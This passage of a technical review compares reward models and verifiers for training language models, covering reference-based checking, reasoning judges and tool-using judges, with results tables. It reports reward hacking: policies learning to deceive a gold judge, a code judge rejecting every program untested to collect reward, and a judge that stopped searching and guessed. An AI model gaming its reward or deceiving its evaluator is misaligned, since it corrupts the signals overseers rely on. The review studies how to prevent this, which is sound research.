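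The paper reports that Math-Verify scores only 8.6% on free text and 45.9% overall. Half of the answers are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%. Math-Verify's scores are probably this low because the paper counted every answer it could not parse as an error. Zhao and colleagues measured 67.0% for Math-Verify on the same benchmark.

Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 harder cases, on which two of five strong models disagreed with the other three. Human annotators found that 709 of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. The best judge in the original tests, GPT-4o, scored 72.6%, and several large models scored well below 70.9% because they accepted too many wrong answers.

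Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty. Zhao and colleagues report 90.3% on the hard cases for GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmark's own prompt. Their method, AutoVerifier, raised this to 92.4%. It looks for mistakes that the verifier repeats across examples and writes small programs to handle some of them. Each program decides only the cases it was written for, and the language model handles the rest. On the standard questions, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 96.3% and AutoVerifier 96.8%.

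The other benchmark, from *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote long answers to them, and experts labelled the answers. The table shows results when the verifier read the whole answer and could reason at length.

| Verifier | Maths | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
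| General-Reasoner's verifier (1.5B) | 68.8 | 75.1 | 73.1 | 94.3 |
| xVerify-9B-C (trained to compare answers) | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-14B (general model) | 85.4 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (general model) | 81.1 | 85.3 | 62.3 | 95.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

A reference answer reduces domain bias but doesn't remove it. Even when given the correct answer, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 33 points higher in physics than in biology. In chemistry and biology, one substance or species may have a formula, a common name and a technical name, and a verifier has to treat them as equivalent.

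Part of the advantage in physics comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. Physics contains about half of the benchmark's right answers, judging by the published recall figures (the share of right answers accepted), so a verifier that accepts too readily loses little there.

General-Reasoner's verifier seems to have this fault. Overall, it accepted 93.0% of right answers and had an accuracy of 79.0%. About 45 of every 100 answers are right, and it accepted about 42 of them. To reach 79 correct verdicts, it must have rejected about 37 of the 55 wrong answers and accepted the other 18, or roughly a third. By the same calculation, Qwen3-14B accepted about a ninth of the wrong answers. Ma and colleagues' agreement test could not have revealed the verifier's fault.

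Trained policies can also find answers that a model-based verifier wrongly accepts, so accuracy on a fixed benchmark may overstate how well the verifier works during training.

### When there is no reliable reference

Good references are hard to get. Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million items from the web, found about 1 million questions with short, checkable answers, and kept about 230,000. They dropped every question that Gemini failed in all eight attempts, since many of those probably had faulty references. That filter also removes questions that are too hard for Gemini, where a judge would most need a reference.

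References can also be wrong or incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. In another study, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong turned out to be right, because the references were incomplete or the comparison had failed. When the researchers replaced 10% of the references with a model's wrong answers, the trained policy lost 1.5 points across five maths tests, and it lost 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. A more accurate verifier cannot fix this, because it would still compare each answer with the wrong reference.

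Dropping the verifier does not remove the need for reference answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes VeriFree, which has the policy reason about a question and then rewards it according to the probability it gives to the reference answer. VeriFree matched or beat training with a model-based verifier on tests including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and it needs less computing power. But it favours the reference's exact wording, so it can give too little credit to a correct answer that is worded differently.

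Most references also cover only the final result. If a policy adds up the wrong list of primes and still gets 77, its answer matches the reference. Su and colleagues' verifier reads only the last line, so it would not catch the error in the list.

Advice and creative writing have no single correct answer to compare a reply against. Someone could write a reference answer for the person worried about their father's driving, but an equally good reply might recommend something else, and a judge that rewarded similarity would give it a lower score. Yan and colleagues left out open-ended questions and proofs because they had no suitable way to check them.

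A reference may still help indirectly on such tasks, as a guide for writing the judge's criteria. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, in which policies scored 35.9 when the criteria came from reference answers and 32.0 when they did not. Someone still has to write those references, and the judge has to decide whether each answer meets the criteria.

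## Does reasoning before scoring help in every domain?

Before it gives a score, a judge without a reference answer can write down what a good reply would need, or solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the reply. Both approaches require a generative reward model and take far more computing time than a scalar model, which only outputs a single number.

Reasoning before scoring has helped most clearly on hard maths. For code, the benefit depends heavily on model size. On safety and factual questions, reasoning has sometimes made the same judge less accurate.

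### Criteria, critique and scores

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-GRM with a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The trained model reads a prompt and all the answers to it, and then works in three steps:

1. It writes criteria for this particular prompt, usually with a weight for each.
2. It critiques each answer against the criteria.
3. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

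For example, a student asked for a broad review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies. The model weighted the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the course at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, which agreed with the label. DeepSeek's scalar model ranked them the other way round.

A preliminary experiment suggested that good criteria make a judge more accurate. Gemma-2-27B, prompted as a judge, got 59.1% of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs right without criteria, 64.0% with its own criteria and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. However, the filter kept only criteria that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict, so they may have contained hints about which answer was better. On IFEval's instruction-following pairs, the filtered criteria raised accuracy by only about 1 point.

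DeepSeek-GRM's training has two stages. In the first, another DeepSeek model judged each training example three times. The researchers threw out judgements with the wrong verdict, and dropped examples as too easy if all three verdicts were right. They also collected some judgements by including the correct verdict in the prompt, although these sometimes left out the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-GRM then learned to imitate the remaining judgements.

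The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model writes four judgements of each example. Each judgement earns

reward = +1 if the best answer gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise

A tie for first place earns −1. The criteria and the critique earn no direct reward, so training improves them only if they lead to better verdicts. The researchers also needed an unusually strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because with a weaker one the model tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as harmlessness.

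Without imitation or reinforcement learning, average accuracy over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE was 66.1%. Imitation alone raised it to 68.8%, reinforcement learning alone to 68.7%, and both together to 69.9%, so the two stages seem to teach the model much the same thing. Removing the criteria from the full method lowered the average to 67.5%.

### Adding up and filtering judgements

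DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers several times, with different criteria each time, and add up the scores:

total for an answer = sum of its scores over all the judgements

One coding example compares a correct program with one that adds an unwanted term. Over three judgements, the correct program scored 8, 9 and 10, and the faulty one scored 8, 5 and 7. The totals were 27 and 20, so the correct program won even though one judgement was a tie. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since 32 judgements can produce any total from 32 to 320.

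The tied judgement included a claim that the correct program had a mistake. To remove such judgements, Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that takes the prompt, the answers and a judgement, and estimates whether the judgement is correct. It rated the tied judgement −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. By default, only the higher-rated half of the judgements count towards the total.

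| Judgements by DeepSeek-GRM-27B | RewardBench | PPE human preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, randomly sampled | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| One, most likely word at each step | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32, all added up | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 32, best-rated 16 added up | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| 32, only the best-rated one used | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

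*Accuracy in per cent.*

The extra judgements add less than the rise from 67.9% to 72.8% suggests. Switching off random sampling gives 69.9% from a single judgement, with no extra compute. Adding up 32 judgements raises this by 1.1 points, and filtering them adds another 1.8.

The gains were also uneven across domains. On PPE Correctness, filtering and adding up judgements raised the average by 3.4 points over the best single judgement, but more than half of this came from IFEval, which rose from 59.8% to 70.4%. Maths rose by 1.2 points and code by 0.7. Code accuracy was still close to guessing, at 50.8%, and combining 32 judgements adds little if the model can't tell which program is right. The overall average of 63.2% is below the 66.7% of DeepSeek's scalar model.

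The last row of the table suggests that the filter does more than remove careless judgements. Using only the best-rated judgement raised PPE Correctness by 2 points but lowered RMB by about 5. DeepSeek's scalar models had the same pattern of strengths, and the filter is itself a scalar model that takes the answers as input. It may therefore be choosing between verdicts partly by how it rates the answers themselves.

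Liu and colleagues also argue that extra judgements can replace a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, while one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. But the larger model had no reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 of the sampled judgements, so a fully trained version might have done better.

### Rubrics for chat, solutions for reasoning

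A rubric, or list of weighted criteria, suits a request for advice better than a maths problem, where correctness matters most. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model that first classifies a prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, which includes safety questions, the model writes a rubric, explains the weights and compares the answers. For reasoning, it solves the problem and checks the answers against its own solution.

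Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote example judgements for nearly 9,000 training pairs. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the correct verdicts and had it write corrected reasoning. They trained RM-R1 on these examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

While preparing their data, Chen and colleagues found a serious flaw in the widely used Skywork preference collection. In about 30% of it, mostly maths and code, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A reward model could learn to spot the marker instead of judging the answers. Chen and colleagues removed this part, but models trained on the full collection may have learned the shortcut, which could help explain why Skywork's early reward models did poorly on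 RM-Bench's maths and code.

The next table shows the effect of adding each part of the method to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| + sorting into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
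| + example judgements (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

*RewardBench accuracy in per cent.*

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The other changes added 0.6 or 0.7 points each. Sorting the prompts helped mainly with reasoning, where the model now solved the problem first. Reinforcement learning had reduced accuracy on ordinary chat. The example judgements restored most of that accuracy, but accuracy on reasoning fell by about a point.

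To test whether reasoning itself helps, the researchers trained the same starting model to give verdicts without reasoning first. RM-R1 beat this version by only 0.5 points on RewardBench (91.4% to 90.9%), but by 3.7 on RM-Bench (79.1% to 75.4%) and 7.1 on RMB (73.0% to 65.9%). RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness, so reasoning also helps outside maths and code.

The direct version did not go through reinforcement learning, which could account for some of the difference. In a smaller comparison that avoids this problem, the researchers used the 9,000 pairs with example judgements to train one model to imitate the reasoning and another to give only the verdict. The reasoning model still led on RMB by 72.0% to 66.9%. However, the model learned its reasoning from Claude and o3, and a language model labelled RMB's pairs, so part of this lead may reflect agreement between language models.

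At 32 billion parameters, as at 7 billion, the best starting model depended on the domain. The RM-R1 model built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 91.8% on RM-Bench maths and 74.1% on code, compared with 80.2% and 66.8% for the version built on Qwen2.5-Instruct. On RMB, the Qwen version scored higher, with 73.0% compared with 69.8%.

The code scores of the DeepSeek-based models rose from 56.2% at 7 billion parameters to 69.5% at 14 billion and 74.1% at 32 billion, so the near-chance scores of small reasoning judges on code don't reflect a general limit of the method. CodeScaler's 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which doesn't reason before scoring, did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model on the same code comparisons (76.9%), but was 12 points behind it on maths.

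### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

An example from *RM-R1* shows the value of a good rubric and a weakness of rewarding only the verdict. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone judged the answers on relevance, coverage and clarity, and picked a list of 11 symptoms. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight and picked a shorter, better-explained list, partly because it judged vision loss to be untypical of the disease. RM-R1's verdict was right, but vision loss is a known complication, since the misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the retina. A reward based only on the verdict does not penalise this mistake.

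*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge both for correct verdicts and for reasoning that is consistent with human judgements. The largest benefit the paper highlights is in code, where training on verdicts alone failed to teach the judge a reliable notion of correctness. Rewarding the reasoning alone did not work either, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

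Written reasoning also can't supply facts the judge can't look up. In one of DeepSeek's failure cases, a user complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. In one new reply, the assistant admitted it had no access to live prices, and in the other it listed new ones. DeepSeek-GRM made price accuracy its most important criterion and credited the second reply for it, though it couldn't check any of the prices. It still preferred the first reply overall. The label favoured the second, but that label is questionable if the new prices were invented.

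### Four verifiers in 14 domains

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* separates the effect of written reasoning from that of scoring individual steps. The researchers trained four verifiers from the same 14-billion-parameter model on VersaPRM's solutions to questions in 14 subjects. One verifier outputs only a number for the whole solution, and another outputs only a number for each step. The other two write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, one on the whole solution and the other on each step.

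The researchers trained the generative verifiers on checks written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, keeping only the checks whose verdicts matched the labels. To score a solution, the generative outcome model averages the probability it gives to "Yes, the answer is correct" over ten written checks.

In maths, as in earlier research, the scalar model that scored each step beat the one that scored the whole solution, and the generative models beat both. Across the 14 subjects, the two scalar models performed about equally, and the generative process model did worse. The generative outcome model was best overall and was not notably worse than the others in any subject. It also did best on GPQA-Diamond. On medical and legal exams, both generative models beat both scalar ones.

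This is good evidence that written reasoning can help outside maths, because the two outcome models had the same starting point and labels. But the generative model also had the advantages of learning from QwQ-32B's reasoning and averaging ten checks.

### Long solutions and noisy labels

One of two proposed explanations for the generative process model's poor result is that longer solutions give a step-by-step judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge is right about each correct step 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass a flawless 5-step solution 90% of the time but a flawless 30-step solution only 55% of the time. The paper also proves that, under assumptions about the errors on each step, the squared error in a process model's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays below a fixed limit.

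Process models learn to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong, so they reject solutions in which the mistake is later corrected. About 15% of the cases in ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions with human labels for each step, had a wrong step but a correct final answer. Both process models did especially badly on these cases, and the larger versions did worse than the smaller ones. But the test counts only the final answer, so rejecting a solution that reached the right answer by luck also counts as an error.

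Both process models became less accurate on longer solutions, but the evidence on length is weaker across subjects than within them. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative process model. For the scalar one it was −0.06, which with so few data points is no evidence of a relationship.

The other explanation is noise in the step labels, which came from a language model. When the researchers flipped some of the human labels in a maths dataset, the scalar process model performed much worse, but the generative one still performed well. They therefore attribute the generative model's failure to the filter that kept only checks that agreed with the labels. A long solution has more steps on which the check and the labels can disagree, so the filter removed many long solutions. The generative process model was left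 with 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the outcome model, and its examples were much shorter than the solutions in the test.

The subjects with the largest length mismatch also had the smallest gains, which fits this account. However, cleaning the labels and loosening the filter did not substantially reduce the mismatch or improve the results. The filter may still be responsible, but the experiments haven't shown that fixing it would help. The experiments also used only supervised training, so process models trained by reinforcement learning might do better.

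### The same judge with reasoning on and off

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM-27B on reasoning but lower on safety. On a sample of 300 RewardBench pairs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6% on reasoning and 73.3% on safety, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 83.8% and 88.0% on the full benchmark. If the sample kept the benchmark's proportions, it had about 75 safety pairs, and DeepSeek-R1's safety score had a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the safety gap.

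However, DeepSeek-R1 had no special training as a judge, so its long reasoning may not explain its lower safety score. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM's judgements became much longer on reasoning pairs and slightly shorter on safety pairs, which also suggests that judging safety requires little reasoning.

Turning reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner test. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning helped most in maths and code. On safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases the paper examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

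*SLMJury* (2026) found that reasoning before scoring often made small judges worse at judging maths. It compared the verdicts of 13 judges under a 10-token limit and an 8,192-token limit. On three maths benchmarks, 8 of the 13 did better with the shorter limit, by 2% to 7% on each benchmark. The effect could reverse for the same judge in another domain, so some models being bad at reasoning doesn't fully explain it.

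The difficulty of the problems may explain the conflict. Two of the benchmarks in *SLMJury*, GSM8K and GSM-Plus, contain grade-school problems, and the best judges scored 92% to 97% on maths overall, so reasoning could improve little. Long reasoning can also lead a judge to abandon a correct first impression. JudgeBench is much harder. "Maths" is therefore too broad a category for deciding when a judge should reason.

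In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language test of legal preferences, reasoning usually improved accuracy, and the language the models reasoned in made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit in domains that depend heavily on knowledge, as law does, but legal questions also require applying rules to facts.

### Is the extra accuracy worth the cost?

In the 14-domain comparison, the scalar verifiers took 0.0005 seconds to score each solution and the generative outcome model took 0.0571, over 100 times as long. At those speeds, scoring 10,000 solutions would take 5 seconds with a scalar model and nearly 10 minutes with the generative one.

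Developers can reduce the delay, but not the amount of computing, by running tasks at the same time. DeepSeek-GRM can produce its judgements in parallel, and Chen and colleagues suggest letting the policy write its next answers while the judge scores the previous ones. If the two jobs take equally long, the judge adds almost no waiting time.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges with and without reasoning to imitate the scores of a stronger "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed test set. The researchers then used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Based on the test set alone, the extra compute for the reasoning judge would have seemed wasteful.

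The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges was much larger when policies were trained on their scores. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges over-optimised, and their scores from the gold judge began to fall. Those trained with reasoning judges reached high gold scores, even when the reasoning judge was much smaller. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge did not close the gap. But the successful policies had partly learned to write answers that deceived the gold judge and other language models, so their high scores do not show that people would find the answers better.

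Several 2026 methods try to save money by reasoning only when it is likely to help. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a reward model that reasons at length only when it is uncertain. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scoring and slower reasoning in one model, so the slow mode can reuse the fast mode's work.

Zhang and colleagues train a separate router to select which pairs need reasoning within a fixed budget. When the mix of prompts changes, for example from easy chat in training to mostly maths, an ordinary router may exceed the budget or skip reasoning where it is needed. They therefore train their router for the worst case among all mixes within a set distance of the training data, and it gave better accuracy within the same budget when the mix changed.

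Methods that use the reward model's own uncertainty to trigger a slower check are less reliable in new domains, because the model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject and so never trigger the check.

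## What do tools add to a reward model's judgement?

A reward model that reasons only in text has to rely on its own counting, arithmetic and memory. One with tools can write a short program or a search query and use the result in its verdict.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how two judges chose between a pair of answers to the same request. The request was for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. The paper's own judge, which can run Python, counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B. It chose A because B contained lower-case letters. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model working in text, counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, but chose B, partly on the grounds that B had more Os.

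### One judgement, step by step

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter to review programming contest submissions. Arbiter receives the problem and the program and can run code in a sandbox, but it has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and an explanation. If it rejects a program that compiles, it also supplies a counterexample, which is code that generates an input meant to make the program fail.

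One program it reviewed solved a problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. The program had already passed every official test. Arbiter took seven turns:

1. It compiled the program and confirmed that it gave the right answers to the examples in the problem.
2. It wrote a slow but simple solver and began comparing the two programs on random inputs.
3. It fixed a mistake in its own test code, then found that starting the program afresh for every input took too long.
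4. It ran 2,000 random cases in one go. The answers all matched, so it stopped looking for wrong answers and turned to running time.
5. It noticed a loop that runs c² times for a group of c cows with the same strategy. It built an input in which all 200,000 cows share one strategy, so the loop has to run 40 billion times. The program exceeded the time limit.
6. It worked through a small case to confirm that the right answer is zero when every game is a tie.
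7. It rejected the program as too slow and submitted the input. A separate contest judge confirmed that the input was legal and that the program failed on it.

After the fourth turn, the evidence favoured accepting the program. A careful reader might have spotted the loop without running anything, but the timed test proved that it was a problem. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, though, and neither the 2,000 matching answers nor the official tests did so here.

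### Training a judge to use code

Xu and colleagues call their judge TIR-Judge, for tool-integrated reasoning. They trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 26,000 examples. Roughly four fifths came from maths, code, general reasoning and instructions that a program can check, and the rest were preferences about helpfulness and safety. The reward for each judgement was

- 1 if the verdict was right, the output had the required format and the tool use met the rules
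- 0.1 if only the verdict was right
- 0 if the verdict was wrong

The rules allowed the judge to run code at most three times, and every run had to be free of errors. On helpfulness and safety prompts, the judge could earn the full reward only if it ran no code. The researchers therefore decided in advance that the judge should not use Python in those two domains, rather than leaving it to discover this.

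The next table compares TIR-Judge with the model it started from and with the largest version of RM-R1, the text-only judge from the last section. The version of TIR-Judge shown, called Zero, was trained without example judgements from a stronger model.

| Pairs | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with Python | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | RM-R1 32B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 63.3 |
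| MATH | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| RM-Bench safety | 88.6 | 88.3 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| RM-Bench chat | 78.6 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 74.2 |

*Pairwise accuracy in per cent; guessing gets 50.*

TIR-Judge improved most over its starting model on tasks where a program can check the answer. Accuracy rose by 22 points on instruction following, 14 on maths and 11 on code, but by only 1 on GPQA's science questions, which often depend on knowing a fact.

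Xu and colleagues emphasise that the 8B TIR-Judge matches RM-R1, a text-only judge four times its size, on PPE Correctness (the first five rows). The two average 75.7% and 75.6%, but only because TIR-Judge does better on IFEval. RM-R1 is ahead on each of the other four sets, averaging 78.8% to TIR-Judge's 74.5%. A larger model seems to help more than Python on maths, code and science, but much less on counting words and letters.

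The table combines the effects of tools and training. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained a second judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with Python was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly more accurate on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs. The table's 5-point gain on safety therefore probably comes from training rather than Python.

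Python also did little for factual questions, because a judge can't compute whether a historical claim is true. On RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on maths (84.1% vs 74.9%) but lower on factuality (64.8% vs 82.7%).

### Checking a solution forwards and backwards

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a verifier check each maths solution twice. In the forward check, the verifier starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. In the backward check, it starts from the final answer, works out what would have to be true for that answer to hold, and checks whether the solution has established it. For example, if a problem requires a positive number and a solution reaches −3 by valid algebra, the verifier might pass every step in the forward check but should notice in the backward check that the answer isn't positive.

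In each direction, the verifier first plans what to check, then carries out the plan, running Python up to three times, and answers "true" or "false". A solution's score is the probability of "true", averaged over the two directions. The researchers trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to do both checks. They first trained it to imitate 15,000 sample checks that had reached the right verdict, then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more examples, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

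For the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem and each verifier picked one.

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao 2023 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (scalar) | 53.8 | 39.7 | 87.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process) | 70.2 | 54.3 | 95.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, the starting model | 72.4 | 51.9 | 92.2 | 36.7 |
| AgentV-RL without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 | – | – |
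| AgentV-RL | 79.0 | 57.4 | 93.3 | 53.3 |

*Share of problems for which the chosen solution was right, in per cent.*

The paper's headline figure, a 25.2-point lead over an outcome reward model, is the gap between AgentV-RL and Skywork on MATH500. Most of that gap doesn't come from the new method, since Qwen3-4B was already 18.6 points ahead of Skywork before any training as a verifier. The process model built for maths is a stronger baseline. It beat AgentV-RL on GSM8K's easy problems and trailed by 3 to 9 points elsewhere, though the gap on AIME is two problems out of 30.

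Python contributed less to the improvement over Qwen3-4B than the structured checks and the training did. With 128 solutions to choose from, the version without Python gained 5.0 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. Python added another 1.6 and 2.3. Across three sizes of solution pool, its contribution ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points. The verifier ran Python a median of once when its verdict was right and zero times when it was wrong.

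Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the verifier could judge individual answers on two other tasks. It had Python for LiveCodeBench's programming problems and web search for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. Its accuracy was 70.9% on LiveCodeBench and 66.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 57.1% and 40.0% for Qwen3-4B. Since the training problems were mathematical, this is some evidence that learning to check answers in one domain helps in others.

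The HotpotQA result is less impressive than it looks. A verifier that scores 40% on yes-or-no verdicts does worse than random guessing, so part of the gain may come from correcting a bias towards one answer. Mistral-Small-24B, a larger general model, scored 63.0%, and with 150 questions a 3-point difference could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tools.

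### Searching for evidence

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to look things up before comparing two long answers. The judge, OpenReward, can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical papers on PubMed. The answers average about 600 tokens, over six times the length of those in RewardBench, so false claims are harder to spot.

The researchers made 27,000 training pairs without human labels. A language model wrote a question based on a document, then answered it once with the document and once from memory. The answer written with the document counted as the better one. The reward was

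reward = verdict + λ × tool choice, if the verdict is right

where the tool-choice term is 1 for searching the appropriate source, and λ is 0.5. A wrong verdict earned nothing, however good the search.

On new pairs made in the same way, OpenReward with 7 billion parameters was right 91.3% of the time. RM-R1, which can't search, reached 68.0% after further training on the same 27,000 pairs. Search also helped large general models without special training, but far less. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 58.3% to 63.2%, and GPT-4o from 54.1% to 62.8%.

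The labels make these scores hard to interpret. They record which answer was written using a document, but an answer from memory can be just as accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the labels on only 33% of the medical pairs without search and 34% with it. A capable model would be unlikely to score so far below chance if the labels reflected quality alone. RM-R1's 68.0% suggests that a judge can only partly predict the labels from style. But OpenReward may often find the source document, or one close to it, and favour the answer that matches. It would then work much like a judge with a reference answer, which is useful but easier than assessing a medical report that draws on many sources.

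On ordinary preference benchmarks, where the pairs were not made this way, the advantage nearly disappeared. OpenReward averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and PandaLM, a set of human preferences about chatbot answers. RRM-7B, a text-only reasoning judge, averaged 78.1%. Hu and colleagues note that OpenReward used far less training data and that its data overlapped less with the test. They also report a lead of more than 9 points over RM-R1 on RewardBench. That lead probably reflects the test set-up, because they measured RM-R1 at 68.3%, whereas Xu and colleagues measured what appears to be the same model at 85.2%.

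Hu and colleagues had OpenReward and RM-R1 each choose the better answers in a general preference dataset, then trained policies on those choices. The gains were modest. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on three knowledge tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0% with OpenReward's choices and to 47.1% with RM-R1's.

### Why access to tools is not enough

The table above suggests that giving Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter barely changed its average on PPE Correctness when it compared pairs of answers. When it scored answers one at a time, its average fell from 61.1% to 56.7%, and its accuracy on IFEval fell from 57.4% to 34.0%, even though a program is well suited to checking IFEval's instructions. Stronger models do better with the interpreter. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on the paired version without any training, but fell from 80.0% to 69.5% on RM-Bench's code pairs.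 According to Xu and colleagues, Gemini sometimes ran code repeatedly until it hit the limit and never reached a verdict.

Training teaches a reward model to use tools well only if the reward encourages useful searches. When Hu and colleagues rewarded OpenReward only for correct verdicts, it stopped searching and guessed, which they call lazy searching. When they rewarded searching even if the verdict was wrong, it searched far too much. Their formula avoids both problems by rewarding a good search only when the verdict is correct.

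Deng and colleagues saw a more extreme form of lazy searching while training Arbiter. Their training set has 20,000 programs, of which 85% are faulty. In a trial run, the reward depended only on whether Arbiter correctly accepted or rejected the program. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and average tool use fell from 4.9 calls per attempt to less than one. Arbiter had apparently learned to reject every program, which is correct for 85% of the training set and requires no tests.

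The remedy was to pay for working counterexamples. When a program is faulty, Arbiter earns

- 0.05 for rejecting it
- 0.05 more if its code for generating an input runs
- 0.10 more if the input is legal
- 0.75 more if the input makes the program fail
- 0.05 more for naming the right kind of failure

Under this scheme, rejecting every program without evidence would earn about 0.04 on average (0.85 × 0.05). A correct acceptance earns the full 1.00, since no single input can prove a program correct. Accepting every program without testing would earn 0.15 on average, better than rejecting everything but much worse than finding real faults.

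The results come from two benchmarks. One has 1,525 faulty programs from a Chinese contest site. The other, USACO-Judge, has 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Two thirds of these programs are faulty, so rejecting every program would score about 67%.

| Judge | Faulty programs broken, both benchmarks | Verdicts right, easier USACO problems | Verdicts right, harder USACO problems |
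|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without tools | 16.1 | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| Same model with tools, untrained | 40.6 | 85.6 | 65.3 |
| Arbiter (same model with tools, trained) | 62.7 | 94.2 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 81.5 | 94.4 | 90.8 |

*Per cent.*

Tools alone more than doubled the share of faulty programs that the model could break. On the harder problems, though, the untrained model's verdicts were no better than rejecting everything, even with tools. Training raised their score by 19 points. GPT-5.5 did better than the trained model without running any code, so a strong enough model can do without a tool that a weaker one needs.

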